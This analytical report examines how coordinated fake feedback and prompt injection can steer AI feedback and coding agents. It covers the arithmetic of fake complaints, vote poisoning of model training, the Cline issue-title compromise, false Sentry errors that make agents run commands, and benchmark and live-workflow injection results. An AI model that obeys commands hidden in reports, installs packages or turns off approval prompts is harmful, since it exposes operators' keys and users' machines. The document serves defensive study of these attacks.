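The codes for a hundred accounts on X, which Cloudflare's feedback tool reads, would therefore cost about $10. The real cost is higher because some purchases fail and the platform may soon close the accounts that work. When the Cambridge team tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, codes from one large vendor worked 21% of the time and codes from another more than 90%. This was largely because the first vendor used virtual phone numbers, which platforms have learned to block, while the second used physical SIM cards. The university lists no prices for Apple or GitHub accounts, so we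 don't know what the cheapest way into those two important channels costs.

Language models have made fake feedback almost free to write. A 100-word bug report is about 130 tokens, the word fragments AI companies charge for. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, that costs just over a tenth of a cent. The instructions to the model add to this, but a batch of differently worded reports should still cost less than one review did in 2017.

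Readers can't easily spot fake reviews written by a language model. In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked people to tell these from real product reviews. People were right 50.8% of the time, about the same as guessing, and language models did no better on the same test. People were too suspicious of praise and especially likely to believe fake negative reviews. The models tended to classify most reviews as real, which is worrying for a feedback agent. However, the study used reviews of ordinary products, and someone can check a bug report's claims against the software.

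Posting fake feedback still takes accounts, and often people. In September 2026, Singapore's consumer regulator alleged that one provider had served about 100 businesses with a mix of AI-written reviews and paid reviewers recruited on Telegram (AsiaOne, *AI-generated reviews, paid Telegram reviewers*, 2026). *Five Stars Only* (Osborne, 2026), a report for the Canadian Anti-Monopoly Project, found that sellers still recruit openly on Facebook and that specialised websites coordinate people or bots. Language models have made only the writing cheaper, so the cost of a campaign now depends mostly on how many accounts it needs and how hard the channel makes it to get them.

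Developers can get fake reviews without a seller by directly asking people such as friends and employees. Martens and Maalej suspect that most fake reviews come from these people. The Canadian phone company Bell had to pay $1.25 million over fake positive reviews of its own app. Someone with enough friends or staff could collect false complaints in the same way, from long-standing accounts that belong to real people.

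### What the stores remove

Apple and Google block fake reviews in large numbers. Apple's *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026) reports that in 2025 the company processed more than 1.3 billion ratings and reviews and blocked nearly 195 million as fraudulent, about 15%. In 2024, it removed more than 143 million out of 1.2 billion, about 12%, according to Apple's *The App Store prevented more than $9 billion in fraudulent transactions* (2025). Google says it blocked 160 million ratings and reviews in 2025, but doesn't say how many it processed.

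These figures show that people attempt a lot of review fraud and that the stores stop a lot of it, but not how much gets through. If Apple caught 90% of the fakes in 2025, about 22 million remained, or 2% of the ratings and reviews it let through. If it caught only half, 195 million remained, or about 18%. The published numbers fit both cases. The rise from 12% to 15% could mean more fraud, better detection or a broader definition of fraud. Neither company reports how many genuine reviews it blocked by mistake.

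There is some evidence that fake reviews stay up. The 8,607 fake reviews that Martens and Maalej matched were all still in Apple's store when they looked, and some of the accounts behind them had been active for years. Jeff Johnson, who makes the browser extension StopTheMadness, complained that "obvious" ratings fraud was going undetected (Lovejoy, 2026, *'Obvious' App Store ratings fraud going undetected by Apple, says StopTheMadness developer*), though one developer's complaint doesn't show how common the problem is.

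The figures also combine written reviews with star ratings, and most ratings have no text for a feedback agent to read. They cover the whole store, while fakes are concentrated in particular apps. Martens and Maalej found that known fakes made up an average of 38% of the reviews for affected apps that were still in the store three months later. Many of these apps had fewer than ten reviews, so buying a handful of fakes was enough to reach a high share.

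### Bans on fake reviews

In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission finalised a rule that bans the use and sale of fake reviews and lets the agency impose civil penalties. The UK government announced a ban the same year, and in the Singapore case a regulator pursued a supplier. These measures aim to protect shoppers. LegitScript's *Seeing Stars* describes the American rule as covering fakes that distort the information consumers use to decide what to buy.

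A false bug report in an app store is also a review that shoppers can read, so a ban on selling fake reviews probably covers it, whatever the buyer's aim. A false issue on GitHub, a made-up support email or a dishonest survey answer is much harder to bring under such a ban, because it is addressed to the company's staff rather than its customers. Other laws, such as those against fraud or unfair competition, might apply instead, depending on the country and on what harm the company could prove.

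The stores' own penalties have a similar gap. Apple threatens to expel developers who manipulate reviews, which matters to a company that buys praise for its own app, but an attacker with no app in the store risks only the accounts that posted the complaints.

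## How many fake reports does it take to change what gets built?

Companies rarely publish their ranking formulas, so an outsider can't work out the number for a real product. An invented example can at least show what the number depends on. Suppose the feedback agent for a photo-sharing app scores each group of complaints like this:

**Priority score = number of distinct accounts × severity**

Severity runs from 1 for a nuisance to 3 for something serious, such as lost data. A real bug makes photo uploads fail. Reports from 120 accounts and a severity of 2 give it a score of 240. An attacker wants the team to remove the login codes that the app texts to users, because a stolen password would then be enough to get into an account. The attacker invents a complaint that the codes permanently lock people out of their photos.

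If the agent gives this complaint a severity of 3, 80 fake accounts would tie with the real bug and 81 would beat it, with a score of 243. The attacker needs 121 accounts at severity 2 and 241 at severity 1. In general, the number of accounts needed is the smallest whole number greater than the rival's score divided by the false complaint's severity. Exaggerating the harm is free and can cut that number by two thirds. At the average price of a phone verification code for X, the codes for 81 accounts would cost about $8.

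The attacker may not need to outscore the upload bug. If the coding agent attempts the top ten complaints every night and the tenth scores 30, then 11 accounts at severity 3 are enough to put the false complaint on the list. As coding agents get cheaper, a company can afford to attempt more complaints, so an attacker needs fewer accounts. More feedback about other problems doesn't necessarily help, because the formula doesn't account for the total amount of feedback. Even if ten thousand people each reported a different fault, the attacker would still need only 81 accounts to reach first place.

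### Limiting what each source can add

One defence is to count at most 20 accounts from each source. Suppose the 120 people with the upload bug are split evenly between app reviews, GitHub, Reddit and support chats. Only 80 of them now count, so the bug scores 160. To beat that, the attacker needs 54 accounts at severity 3, which score 162. These have to be spread over at least three sources, for instance 20 in each of two sources and 14 in a third.

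The cap reduces the number of fake accounts the attacker needs from 81 to 54, because it cuts the real bug's score by a third. It also forces the attacker to get into three channels. That could be a real obstacle if most channels were hard to enter, but here the attacker can skip the support chats and use the other three. The cap also makes severity more important. At severity 2, reaching the cap in all four channels would only produce a tie, and the attacker would need a fifth.

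Caps work badly for bugs that people report in one place. If all 120 complaints had come through Google Play, perhaps because the bug affects only Android phones, it would score 40. Fourteen fake accounts in a single source would outscore it.

Requiring a complaint to appear in two sources before the agent considers it is much weaker on its own. One person can meet that requirement with a Reddit account and an app store account. The complaint would score only 6 in this example, so it would rank near the bottom of a long list, but an agent that works through every complaint it accepts would still get to it. Brex also has a two-source rule, but only as one of six criteria.

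### Changing or burying a real complaint

An attacker can also add fake reports to the group about the real bug. Suppose that in 100 of the 120 reports, users say only that uploads fail, and in the other 20 they correctly add that it happens with large files. The attacker posts 21 reports blaming one of the app's security checks. If the agent writes the most frequently named cause into the ticket, the ticket will name the security check, and a coding agent may try to fix the bug by weakening that check. This takes 21 accounts instead of 81. The fake reports also raise the group's score to 282, so the genuine complaints help move a ticket with a false explanation to the top of the ranking. A cap on each source may not prevent this, since it limits how many accounts the agent counts but not how many reports it reads.

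The same method can make a real bug look harmless. If the 21 accounts reported that uploads always work on the second try, the agent might lower the severity to 1. The group's score would drop to 141, and 48 accounts could then push the false complaint about login codes above it. The number of reports needed to change the severity depends on how the agent sets it.

If the team fixes the top five complaints each week and the upload bug ranks first, the attacker needs to place five false complaints above it to keep it from being fixed. At 81 accounts per complaint, that takes 405 reports but only 81 accounts, because the formula counts distinct accounts within each group and the same accounts can make all five complaints. An operator could let each account support only one complaint a week, which would raise the number of accounts needed to 405, but honest users who ran into two bugs would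 then have to choose between them. If the upload bug ranked fifth, one false complaint would be enough.

### Comparing the counting rules

The table shows what it takes for the false complaint to overtake the real bug at severity 3. It assumes that each genuine user posts once and that 40 of the 120 are paying customers.

| What the agent counts | Real bug's score | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
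| Every report | 240 | 81 reports, possibly all from one account |
| Distinct accounts | 240 | 81 accounts |
| Distinct accounts, at most 20 per source | 160 | 54 accounts across three sources |
| Verified customers only | 80 | 27 customer accounts |

Counting every report is the worst option because a few accounts can outweigh everyone else. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) found that four accounts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had written 131,399 comments. That was 32.4% of the total, from 0.02% of the users. A system that counted comments rather than accounts would have given those four users almost a third of the influence.

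Counting accounts only helps if accounts are hard to get. ERC-8004 is a blockchain system in which users rate AI agents. Its only built-in defence is a ban on rating your own agent. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) reports that the ban is easy to get around and that coordinated groups can mass-produce ratings. The researchers looked for suspected Sybil accounts partly by checking whether several had received their first funds from the same source. When they removed the ratings from suspect accounts, many of the rated agents had no valid ratings left. For a feedback agent, this would mean that some complaints have no real users behind them.

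Counting only verified customers lets the attacker win with 27 accounts instead of 81, but each account costs more. If the app charges $10 a month, 27 subscriptions cost $270, compared with about $8 in phone codes for 81 accounts on X. The price protects a company only if customers have to pay it. A business with 27 employees on its plan could supply all 27 accounts, so a company that sells software to businesses should probably count each business once. The drawback of counting only verified customers is that it ignores everyone else, including people on the free plan and security researchers who have found a serious flaw.

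### When a language model weighs the complaints

Some feedback agents probably don't use a formula like this. If a language model instead reads the reports and picks the most important issues, the number of accounts that sent the reports may hardly matter.

*Voluntary Servitude* (Zendel, Levy and colleagues, 2026) is the closest published test. It asked language models to recommend travel services, such as a taxi driver or a surf school, from a page of reviews. Some reviews were fakes that accused the real businesses of endangering customers and recommended a fictitious competitor. The fakes contained no instructions to the model. In one part of the study, which used a page of 120 reviews, the models chose the fictitious business 78% of the time when 32 reviews were fake and 74% of the time when four were. In the worked example, four accounts at severity 3 would score 12, compared with 240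 for the real bug.

In the main experiment, a quarter of the reviews on each page were fake, and their effect depended heavily on what they said. The models picked the fictitious business in 60.4% of cases when the fakes described a danger, but in only 8.2% when they accused its competitors of unethical behaviour, about the same as when they praised it. Adding fake upvotes to the safety warnings changed the result by at most 3.4 percentage points. Across all ten kinds of service, the safety warnings worked 86.5% of the time on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite but 22.5% on Claude Haiku 4.5.

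Zendel and colleagues then told the models to treat a safety claim as unverified if only a small minority of sources made it, or if the accounts behind it looked too much alike. Across three models, this one instruction reduced the attack's success rate from 68.4% to 3.6%, but the attackers didn't adapt their reviews to it. The instruction also makes the number of fake reports matter again, since an attacker who knows about it can use more accounts and vary the wording. It also means that the models should treat a true warning from one person as unverified until someone else confirms it.

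These results may not carry over to software, because choosing a taxi driver from reviews is different from deciding what to fix, and a coding agent can check some complaints against the code. Still, the test suggests that an operator who lets a model judge importance shouldn't assume it weighs four complaints against 116 the way a formula would.

The number of fakes needed also depends on how the agent finds its material. In another experiment from the study, the system first searched a set of review pages and passed only the best matches to the model. The attack worked in 30% to 57% of cases with a keyword search, depending on how many pages the model received, and in 1% to 31% with a search that compared meanings. Brex's first agent searches for set keywords, so an attacker who guessed them would have a better chance of getting fake reports read.

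Posting in the right place can also help an attacker. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zendel et al., 2026) found that agents that search the web and write reports often return to the same public pages for related questions. One page could turn up in as many as 48% of the searches on a topic. A single comment on a busy Reddit thread might therefore reach an agent when dozens of posts elsewhere don't.

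### Votes that changed a model

AI companies also collect feedback through the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a chatbot's answers, and they may use the votes to train later versions. A false vote can therefore change the product directly, without a ticket. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether one ordinary user could use these buttons to change a model's answers to everyone else.

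The researchers' simulated attacker asked the model to choose at random between a normal answer and a false one, then gave a thumbs-up to the false one. In one case, the false answer described an imaginary animal as real. The researchers trained Zephyr-7B-beta, a small open model, on 200 of these votes mixed with 1,800 ordinary ones from a public dataset. They then questioned the model without the attacker's instructions.

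| What the attacker promoted | Model picked it from two options | Model produced it in an open answer |
|---|---|---|
| An imaginary animal | 51% to 65%, up from 5% | Practically never |
| False financial news | 80.7%, up from about 34% | Practically never |
| Insecure code | 53% | 60% |

For the false news, 100 votes were enough to have a statistically significant effect. The model still chose the false claim 73% of the time when there were 100 ordinary votes for every false one, 10,000 in all. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the false votes all move the model in the same direction, while the ordinary votes are mostly about other things and don't counteract them. Similarly, in the worked example, complaints about other faults don't reduce the score of a false complaint.

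The attack mostly failed on open answers, which are a better guide to what users would see. Even when half of 10,000 votes were false, only 16% of the model's open answers contained the false claim. The attack did succeed on code, where it only had to make the model favor a bad practice it could already produce, and this is the most worrying result for a company that sells a coding agent.

The attack also looks weaker with another common training method. The paper calls the effect comparable, but it reports only 11% for questions with two options and 5% for open answers. GPT-5, a much larger model, also gave the false answer about 43% of the time when asked to choose at random. The researchers couldn't train GPT-5 on the votes, so this shows only that an attacker could get it to produce false answers to vote for.

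The experiment did not test any real company's training process, and a real one may well filter votes before using them. A company could easily limit one user casting 200 votes for the same claim, for instance by counting each account once per topic. The attacker would then need 200 accounts, or 100 if the smaller number still worked, and would again have to pay for them.

### Campaigns against real product decisions

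Fake accounts have joined public campaigns to change a product, but it is much easier to show that the accounts were fake than that they changed the company's decision.

In August 2025, the American restaurant chain Cracker Barrel announced a simpler logo without the man leaning on a barrel. Many people were furious, and the company dropped the new logo about a week later. "We said we would listen, and we have," it said in a statement quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Cracker Barrel Scraps New Logo After Social Media Backlash* (2025).

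Two companies that analyse social media found signs of fake activity. PeakMetrics judged that 44.5% of 52,000 posts on X from the first 24 hours looked automated, compared with 24% of more than two million posts over the two and a half weeks to September 5. Some accounts had posted the same boycott message 10 to 20 times each, which would have a large effect on any system that counts posts. Cyabra's *How Fake Profiles Amplified Cracker Barrel’s $100M Logo Crisis* put the share of fake profiles at 21%. These figures measure different things, and neither company says how often its method mistakes a real person for a bot. For example, PeakMetrics treats identical wording as a clear sign of templated posts, but real people also copy slogans. Both companies also benefit commercially if the problem looks serious. Still, a fair number of the accounts were probably fake.

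Cyabra calls the campaign successful because the share price fell by 10.5% while the fake accounts were most active and the company then gave in. This timing doesn't show that the fake accounts caused either event. Investors could have been reacting to real customers or to the news coverage. Cyabra counted 3,268 direct responses from genuine profiles to the fake ones, which is not many for a dispute of this size.

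Cracker Barrel faced other pressures too. President Trump publicly told it to go back to the old logo (Durbin, 2026, *Cracker Barrel CEO steps down nearly a year after logo change*). On the day of the reversal, a senior White House official said the company had called him that evening, according to Fox Business' *Cracker Barrel tight lipped as logo switch incites backlash*.

Real customers also stayed away. *Cracker Barrel sees lower sales, weaker customer traffic ahead in coming year* (Durbin, 2025) reported that restaurant traffic was down 1% in early August and dropped 8% after the announcement. In December it was still down by about 11%, according to *Cracker Barrel logo backlash continues to hit sales* (Axios, 2025). The fall in visits shows that at least part of the anger was real. Bots may have helped to spread it, but PeakMetrics itself says that they didn't start it. Most of these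 traffic figures cover the weeks after the reversal, so the executives couldn't have based the reversal on them. The company later planned to let the nine million members of its loyalty programme give feedback after each visit, which would give it a source much closer to the verified customers in the table.

The campaign for the "Snyder Cut" lasted much longer. For more than two years, fans of the director Zack Snyder demanded his version of the 2017 superhero film *Justice League*, which another director had reworked. In May 2020, the streaming service HBO Max announced that it would release Snyder's version. Rolling Stone later obtained two reports commissioned by HBO Max's parent company, WarnerMedia. According to the magazine's article *Fake Accounts Fueled the 'Snyder Cut' Online Army*, the reports found that at least 13% of the accounts in the conversation were fake, compared with the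 3% to 5% that experts told the magazine was usual.

Here there is good evidence that the campaign as a whole mattered. In the announcement, the HBO Max executive Robert Greenblatt called the fans' slogan "a daily drumbeat in our offices and inboxes" and said that the company was giving them what they had asked for. But executives like to tell fans such things, and *Online bot army helped campaign HBO Max for unprecedented ‘Snyder Cut’* (Marquardt, 2022) reported that Snyder said the studio would never have released the film unless it made business sense.

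The evidence that the fake accounts mattered is much weaker. Rolling Stone concludes that a fandom amplified by fake accounts "helped shake down a major studio". But the main WarnerMedia report dates from April 2021, almost a year after the announcement, and also covers a later campaign for more of Snyder's films. The 13% therefore doesn't measure what share of the accounts were fake when the executives made their decision. An analyst at Graphika, one of the firms the magazine consulted, said most of the activity in a further wave in 2022 came from real and passionate fans.

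One way to judge the effect of fake accounts is to remove them and see whether the decision would change. If 13% of the 120 accounts behind the upload bug were fake, 104 real ones would remain and the score would fall from 240 to 208. This would change the order only if another complaint scored between 208 and 240. An operator with a formula can run this test in seconds. The test isn't possible for Cracker Barrel and HBO Max, because people made those decisions for several reasons at once and some real customers may have joined in because of the fake posts.

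### No test of a complete feedback agent

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test that follows coordinated false reports through a complete feedback agent, from the first post to the ticket or finished code. Zendel and colleagues tested systems that find reviews, read them and recommend a business, but not ones that write tickets or code. Hillel and colleagues tested training on votes, and the evaluations of review-mining tools didn't include reviews written to mislead them. Nobody has shown publicly how many false complaints it would take for Brex's agents or OpenAI's Product Feedback Router to act on one, or whether the later stages would catch it.

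A company could fairly easily measure this for its own system. It could run a copy of the agent on last year's feedback, adding the same false complaint from 2, 20 and then 80 accounts, and record whether the complaint led to a ticket, a pull request or a merged change. It would need to repeat the test with different severities and sources, since these matter as much as the number of accounts in the worked example.

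## Can a report take control of the agent that reads it?

An attacker who relies on false complaints has to make an invented problem look common or serious. Prompt injection can remove that need. If the agent follows a command written into a report, one report may be enough, and its priority score doesn't matter as long as the agent reads it.

### One stream of text

Ordinary software can separate commands from data. A properly written web form saves whatever a visitor types into the name field as a name, even if it is a line of code. A language model, however, receives the operator's directions, the user's report and the results of the agent's earlier steps as one sequence of tokens. Nakibly and Babo explain in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) that the model has no reliable way to tell which tokens are instructions and which are data.

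The operator can put markers around the report and tell the model to treat everything between them as data. This may help, but the markers and the instruction are text in the same sequence as the report, and nothing outside the model enforces them.

Models also give some text more authority than other text. In *GitInject*, Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) distinguish two levels of authority for coding agents. Issue text has the authority of an ordinary user, and the leading models increasingly resist commands placed there. A project's instruction files, which tell an agent how to work on that project, have the operator's authority, so a command there is more likely to work.

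Feedback agents are difficult to protect from malicious instructions because they are supposed to act on what people write. A model that summarises news articles can ignore every instruction in them, but a coding agent can't do the same with a bug report. Following steps such as "Install the latest version, open a large file and press save" may be the only way to reproduce the bug. The model has to judge whether each instruction belongs to the task, and an attacker will try to write one that seems to.

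The damage depends on what the agent can do. If it can only apply labels, a malicious report can at most make it apply the wrong ones. Many agents on GitHub can also change code, use secret access keys, or run commands in a shell, a text interface for controlling the computer.

On GitHub, an attacker can also hide the command from people by writing it as an HTML comment, which the website never displays. Most agents receive the raw text, including the comment. A maintainer may therefore see an ordinary bug report while the agent gets the same report with a command at the end.

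### The Cline compromise

Cline is an open-source coding agent with about five million installs. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers set up Claude to triage new issues. Anyone with a GitHub account could trigger it by opening an issue. The issue's title went straight into Claude's instructions, and Claude could run shell commands.

The security researcher Adnan Khan found the flaw within days and later described it in *Clinejection*. He tested an attack on a copy of the repository, using a report whose title looked like an error message and told Claude to install a helper package. Installing a package can automatically run a script that comes with it, so Claude had no chance to inspect the script first. The model, Claude Opus 4.5, complied in every attempt.

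The triage job had access to few secrets, but it shared a cache, a store of reusable files, with the job that published Cline's nightly test versions. An attacker could plant altered files in the cache, wait for the nightly job to load them, and steal that job's publishing keys, which also worked for Cline's regular releases.

Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 and followed up three times without getting a useful reply. He published his findings on 9 February, and Cline removed the triage job the same day. It also replaced its publishing keys but deleted the wrong key for npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages, so the exposed one stayed valid. On 10 February, an anonymous person told Khan that they had working keys. A week later, someone used the exposed key to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool that also installed a separate AI agent called OpenClaw.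 The unauthorised version was available for about eight hours, according to SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised*. Grith's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* puts the number of downloads at about 4,000.

Grith presents the issue title as the attacker's way in. This is probably right, but Khan, who found signs of cache tampering from around the start of February, calls the triage job the most obvious route without being sure that the intruder used it. His own test covered the first step, from the title to a running script. The release on 17 February also depended on a human mistake, since the stolen key would have been useless if Cline had cancelled it eight days earlier.

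### False errors in Sentry

Some of the feedback developers receive comes from software rather than people. A service called Sentry automatically collects error reports when a website or app fails. To let visitors' browsers send these reports, a website includes a key in its public code. The key only allows sending reports, but anyone can copy it and send made-up errors. An attacker doesn't need an account, so this channel is as open as a feedback widget without a login.

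In June 2026, Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* showed that a false error report can make a coding agent run an attacker's command. Developers can connect a coding agent to Sentry so that it can look up errors and fix them. Tenet sent Sentry false errors containing a command, in a section formatted like Sentry's own advice on fixing a problem. When a developer asked the agent to deal with the open errors, it fetched the false one and ran the command with the developer's access rights. An attacker could have used this to steal passwords, cloud keys or private code. Telling the agents to ignore untrusted data didn't prevent the attack, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*.

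Tenet found 2,388 organisations whose Sentry keys would let an attacker submit false errors. An agent wouldn't necessarily act on those errors, because some of these organisations may not have connected a coding agent to Sentry, and others may require the agent to ask before it runs a command. Tenet saw more than 100 agents act on the errors it sent.

It also reported a success rate of 85%, but accounts disagree about what the figure measures. Infosecurity Magazine says it is the rate across the most popular agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, and mentions more than 100 real-world targets. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* attributes it to controlled tests. Forkast says the agent tested was Claude Code. The attack evidently works often, but the figure is hard to apply to any particular agent without knowing the model and the number of attempts.

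Tenet also sells security for AI agents, and its claim that the attack is "invisible to every security control" is too broad. A developer who has to approve each command could notice a strange one.

Tenet told Sentry about the problem on 3 June. According to The Next Web, Sentry acknowledged it but declined to fix the root cause, which it called "technically not defensible", and added a filter that blocks one specific piece of text. An attacker can get around such a filter by rewording the command. Still, Sentry has a point, because it can't easily refuse false errors while accepting reports from every visitor's browser, and the developer's agent, not Sentry, ran the command.

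### What gets past coding agents

In *IssueTrojanBench*, Singh, Yang and Chen (2026) measured how often such attacks work on three coding agents: Codex Desktop, Cursor and Claude Code. They turned six genuine issues from two Python projects into 696 malicious ones, as Promptfoo's *Malicious GitHub Issue Injection Against Coding Agents* describes, and gave each to six combinations of agent and model. The attack got past every safeguard in 66.5% of the 4,176 runs.

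The result depended heavily on what the attacker wanted. These figures come from a summary by Vaughan (2026), also titled *IssueTrojanBench*:

| What the malicious text called for | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Installing a made-up software package | 96.6% |
| Changing the agent's settings so that it stops asking for approval | 84.7% |
| Creating a hidden script that contacts the attacker | 59.8% |
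| Overloading the computer | 24.9% |

Programmers install packages all the time, so a request to install one doesn't look suspicious, even when the package is fictitious. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused every hidden script and every attempt to overload the computer, but complied with 83.3% of the requests to install packages and 69.4% of the requests to change settings.

The choice of agent made no visible difference. GPT-5.3 Codex failed in 84.8% of runs in both Codex Desktop and Cursor, and Sonnet 4.6 failed in 41.1% of runs in both Cursor and Claude Code. GPT-5.4 failed in 73.6% of runs in Codex Desktop, and the overall average implies about the same rate in Cursor.

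Vaughan also breaks down the roughly 1,400 unsuccessful runs by the defence that stopped them. The model openly refused in 82.9% of them. In the other 17.1%, it distrusted the source of the text, usually the description attached to an image. The agents' own controls, such as approval prompts, stopped none. Singh and colleagues tested the agents as companies deploy them, so this result is weak evidence about stricter settings.

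Attacks in ordinary text succeeded 72.2% of the time, whether or not a person could see them. Translating them, putting them in capitals or shrinking the font had no measurable effect either. Hiding a command only helps an attacker get it past human readers, and a company that lets an agent work through its tickets overnight may have no one reading them.

The 4,176 runs used only six original issues, so they are less varied than their number suggests. But the experiment resembles a feedback agent's work more closely than most others, because the issue was the agent's assignment.

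### Tests on live systems

An attack can fail even if the agent decides to follow the command. The command may look for a key that isn't there, or the system may block the connection to the attacker. Isbarov and colleagues therefore ran their attacks on real GitHub workflows, the automated jobs that start when somebody opens an issue or a pull request. These jobs are common. In September 2026, a GitHub search for mentions of Anthropic's version alone found about 30,300 workflow files.

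The team created temporary repositories, attacked the agents in them, and checked whether a key had leaked or something had changed. For attacks meant to make a code review miss a malicious change, a language model judged the outcome and the researchers checked every verdict. They tried 11 attacks on five workflows built around Claude, Codex, Gemini and Cline. Each of the four products was vulnerable to at least one high-severity attack. On GitHub, each attack gave the same result in all five repetitions.

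The most serious attacks used instruction files. The attacker opens a pull request that adds such a file, the workflow copies the proposed files onto the machine where the agent runs, and the agent loads the new file with the operator's authority. The attacker can thus give the agent orders before anyone has accepted the pull request. People who can only write an app review or a forum post can't add files this way, so a feedback agent is exposed to this attack if it also reviews pull requests from strangers, but not if it reads only such feedback.

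The Gemini results warrant some caution because Isbarov and colleagues used a riskier workflow than the one Google supplies. They changed the event that starts the workflow so that the job could use secret keys while handling an outsider's pull request.

They also compared their live results with three simulated tests, in which an agent's commands go to an imitation computer. Of 69 possible routes of attack, 14 worked on the live systems. One simulation, AgentDojo, missed ten of those 14 and wrongly predicted success for eight of the other 55. InjecAgent and ToolEmu predicted that nothing would work, so they matched the live results 79.7% of the time despite missing every successful attack. In one case, the real machine had stored an access key in a file. The imitation didn't contain that file, so the command that worked on the real machine returned nothing. A company that tests its agent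 only in a simulation could wrongly conclude that the agent is safe.

Some live attacks failed because the system kept the keys out of the agent's reach or blocked its access to the network. All the workflows ran without human approval. Isbarov and colleagues point out that a maintainer could block all of these attacks by refusing to let the agent start, but once the maintainer lets it start, the agent is as exposed as it was without approval.

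### Attacks that people have posted

Researchers wrote all the attacks in these experiments. To find out what people actually post, Nakibly and Babo searched 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments on GitHub for hidden text addressed to AI systems. These included every public issue and pull request created from June to September 2026, about 95 million in total. The rest came from an archive that goes back to August 2025 but is far from complete.

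Searching for typical phrases didn't work. The researchers tried 3,721 of them on one month of posts, and after they had removed the output of review tools and text by repository owners, 123 candidates remained. Of these, 116 were false alarms, such as coincidental wording or people discussing prompt injection. They decided to look for HTML comments instead, whatever the comments contained, and narrowed the results down in stages:

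| Stage | Items left |
|---|---|
| All issues, pull requests and comments | 142,716,078 |
| With hidden text, apart from known machine markers | 4,902,477 |
| Flagged by a small, fast model | 34,448 |
| Kept by a stronger model | 13,141 |
| With text that didn't come only from a project's template | 5,251 |
| Confirmed by human reviewers | 2,281 |

The template check removed 60% of what the stronger model had kept. Many projects provide a form for new issues or pull requests, and GitHub copies the form's hidden notes into every new post. Without the check, the researchers would have blamed thousands of contributors for text they hadn't written.

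Reviewers then examined each of the remaining 5,251 items on GitHub, along with the project's code where necessary. They removed false alarms, projects' tests of their own agents, harmless tests declared as such, and markers that no AI system seemed to read. To check consistency, another reviewer labelled 243 of the items without seeing the first labels, and the team discussed the disagreements.

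Human review was essential. The stronger model labelled 1,019 of these items as attacks, but the reviewers confirmed only 32. They found another 11 among items the model had given a milder label. An operator using this model as an alarm would therefore have had about 31 false alarms for every real attack and missed a quarter of the attacks the reviewers found.

Nakibly and Babo counted a text as an attack if it tried to make somebody else's agent act against that party's interests. Forty-three texts met this definition, or about one in 3.3 million items. Two thirds of the 2,281 confirmed texts were notes that projects had written for their own agents. Most of the others told an AI reviewer which language or tone to use, or told contributors' agents what not to touch.

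The attackers chose their targets with some care. Of the 43 attacks, 24 targeted a particular agent that the project ran, and 17 of those targeted a triage agent. Nineteen attacks appeared in repositories owned by Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic. Nine attacks named the agent's actual tools or output fields, so the attacker must have read its configuration first.

Nineteen attacks tried to steal secrets, the most common goal. Eight tried to forge the agent's verdict, for instance with a note falsely claiming that the issue had already passed review. The other 16 tried to use the agent for something else. One account made 11 of these with copies of the same bait, which instructed any agent working on the issue to promote the account's projects. Another of the 16 accompanied a feature request for a small game.

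Some of the attackers may have been security researchers. Six attacks sent data to services that researchers often use to prove that an attack works, although criminals can use them too. The accounts had a median age of 2.8 years, and only two were less than a month old, so a rule against new accounts would have stopped very few of these attacks.

On 10 November, 34 of the 43 attacks were still online with their hidden text intact, some of them in issues that maintainers had closed. Closing an issue doesn't delete its text, and GitHub's triage agent searches earlier issues whenever a new one arrives. An attack can therefore reach an agent that didn't exist when the attack was written.

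Attackers could also forge the notes that projects leave for their own agents, because anyone who can comment can type the same text. In ten projects, the researchers found 47 notes that recorded an approval, a change ready to merge or a skipped check. They didn't see anyone forge a project's real notes, and they didn't check whether the agents verify who wrote them. Brex's agents also leave hidden notes for each other in the metadata of their tickets. Those tickets are in a private tracker, which is safer only as long as the agents can't mistake a customer's quoted words for their own metadata.

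The true number of attacks on GitHub must be higher than 43. The census left out visible commands, which worked just as well as hidden ones in the experiment by Singh and colleagues, and the two models may have missed some hidden ones. The census also didn't cover app reviews, social media posts or support emails. Nakibly and Babo cite earlier studies that found injected commands in about 13 of every million web pages and in about 1% of résumés. Those rates are too far apart for either to help much in estimating the rate for user feedback.

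### Replaying the attacks

Nakibly and Babo then tested whether the 43 attacks would work. They gave each one to five models, along with a short description of the targeted agent's job and imitation tools for running commands, reading files, adding labels and posting comments. They recorded which tools each model tried to use in its first response, then repeated the test without the attack's hidden text. They counted an attack as successful only if the model took the attacker's action with that text but not without it.

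Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra never complied with an attack. GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest and fastest of the five, complied with eight (19%), one of them only partly. It followed four of the eight attempts to forge a verdict and four of the 19 attempts to steal secrets. Seven of its eight failures involved triage agents, which is a concern because a company that runs an agent on every new issue has a good reason to pick a small, cheap model.

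Resisting the attacks also left some issues without a label. Sonnet gave no answer to 16 of the 43 items, and Opus gave none to 22. The attacker got nothing from those items, but an unlabeled issue might satisfy an attacker who wants to block a fix. They could post a suspicious command under somebody else's genuine bug report and hope that the agent refuses to handle it. The replay didn't test this.

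When the researchers removed the HTML comments, no model complied with any of the attacks. They suggest removing only comments that outsiders wrote, because many projects rely on their own. This would not remove a command in the visible part of a report.

### Why the success rates run from 0% to 85%

| Attack | Models | What counted as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| False errors in Sentry | Unclear | The agent ran the command | 85% |
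| Malicious issues given to coding agents | GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | The attack got past every safeguard | 41% to 85%, depending on the model |
| Routes into live GitHub workflows | Models in the Claude, Codex, Gemini and Cline workflows | The attack worked on the real system | 14 of 69 routes |
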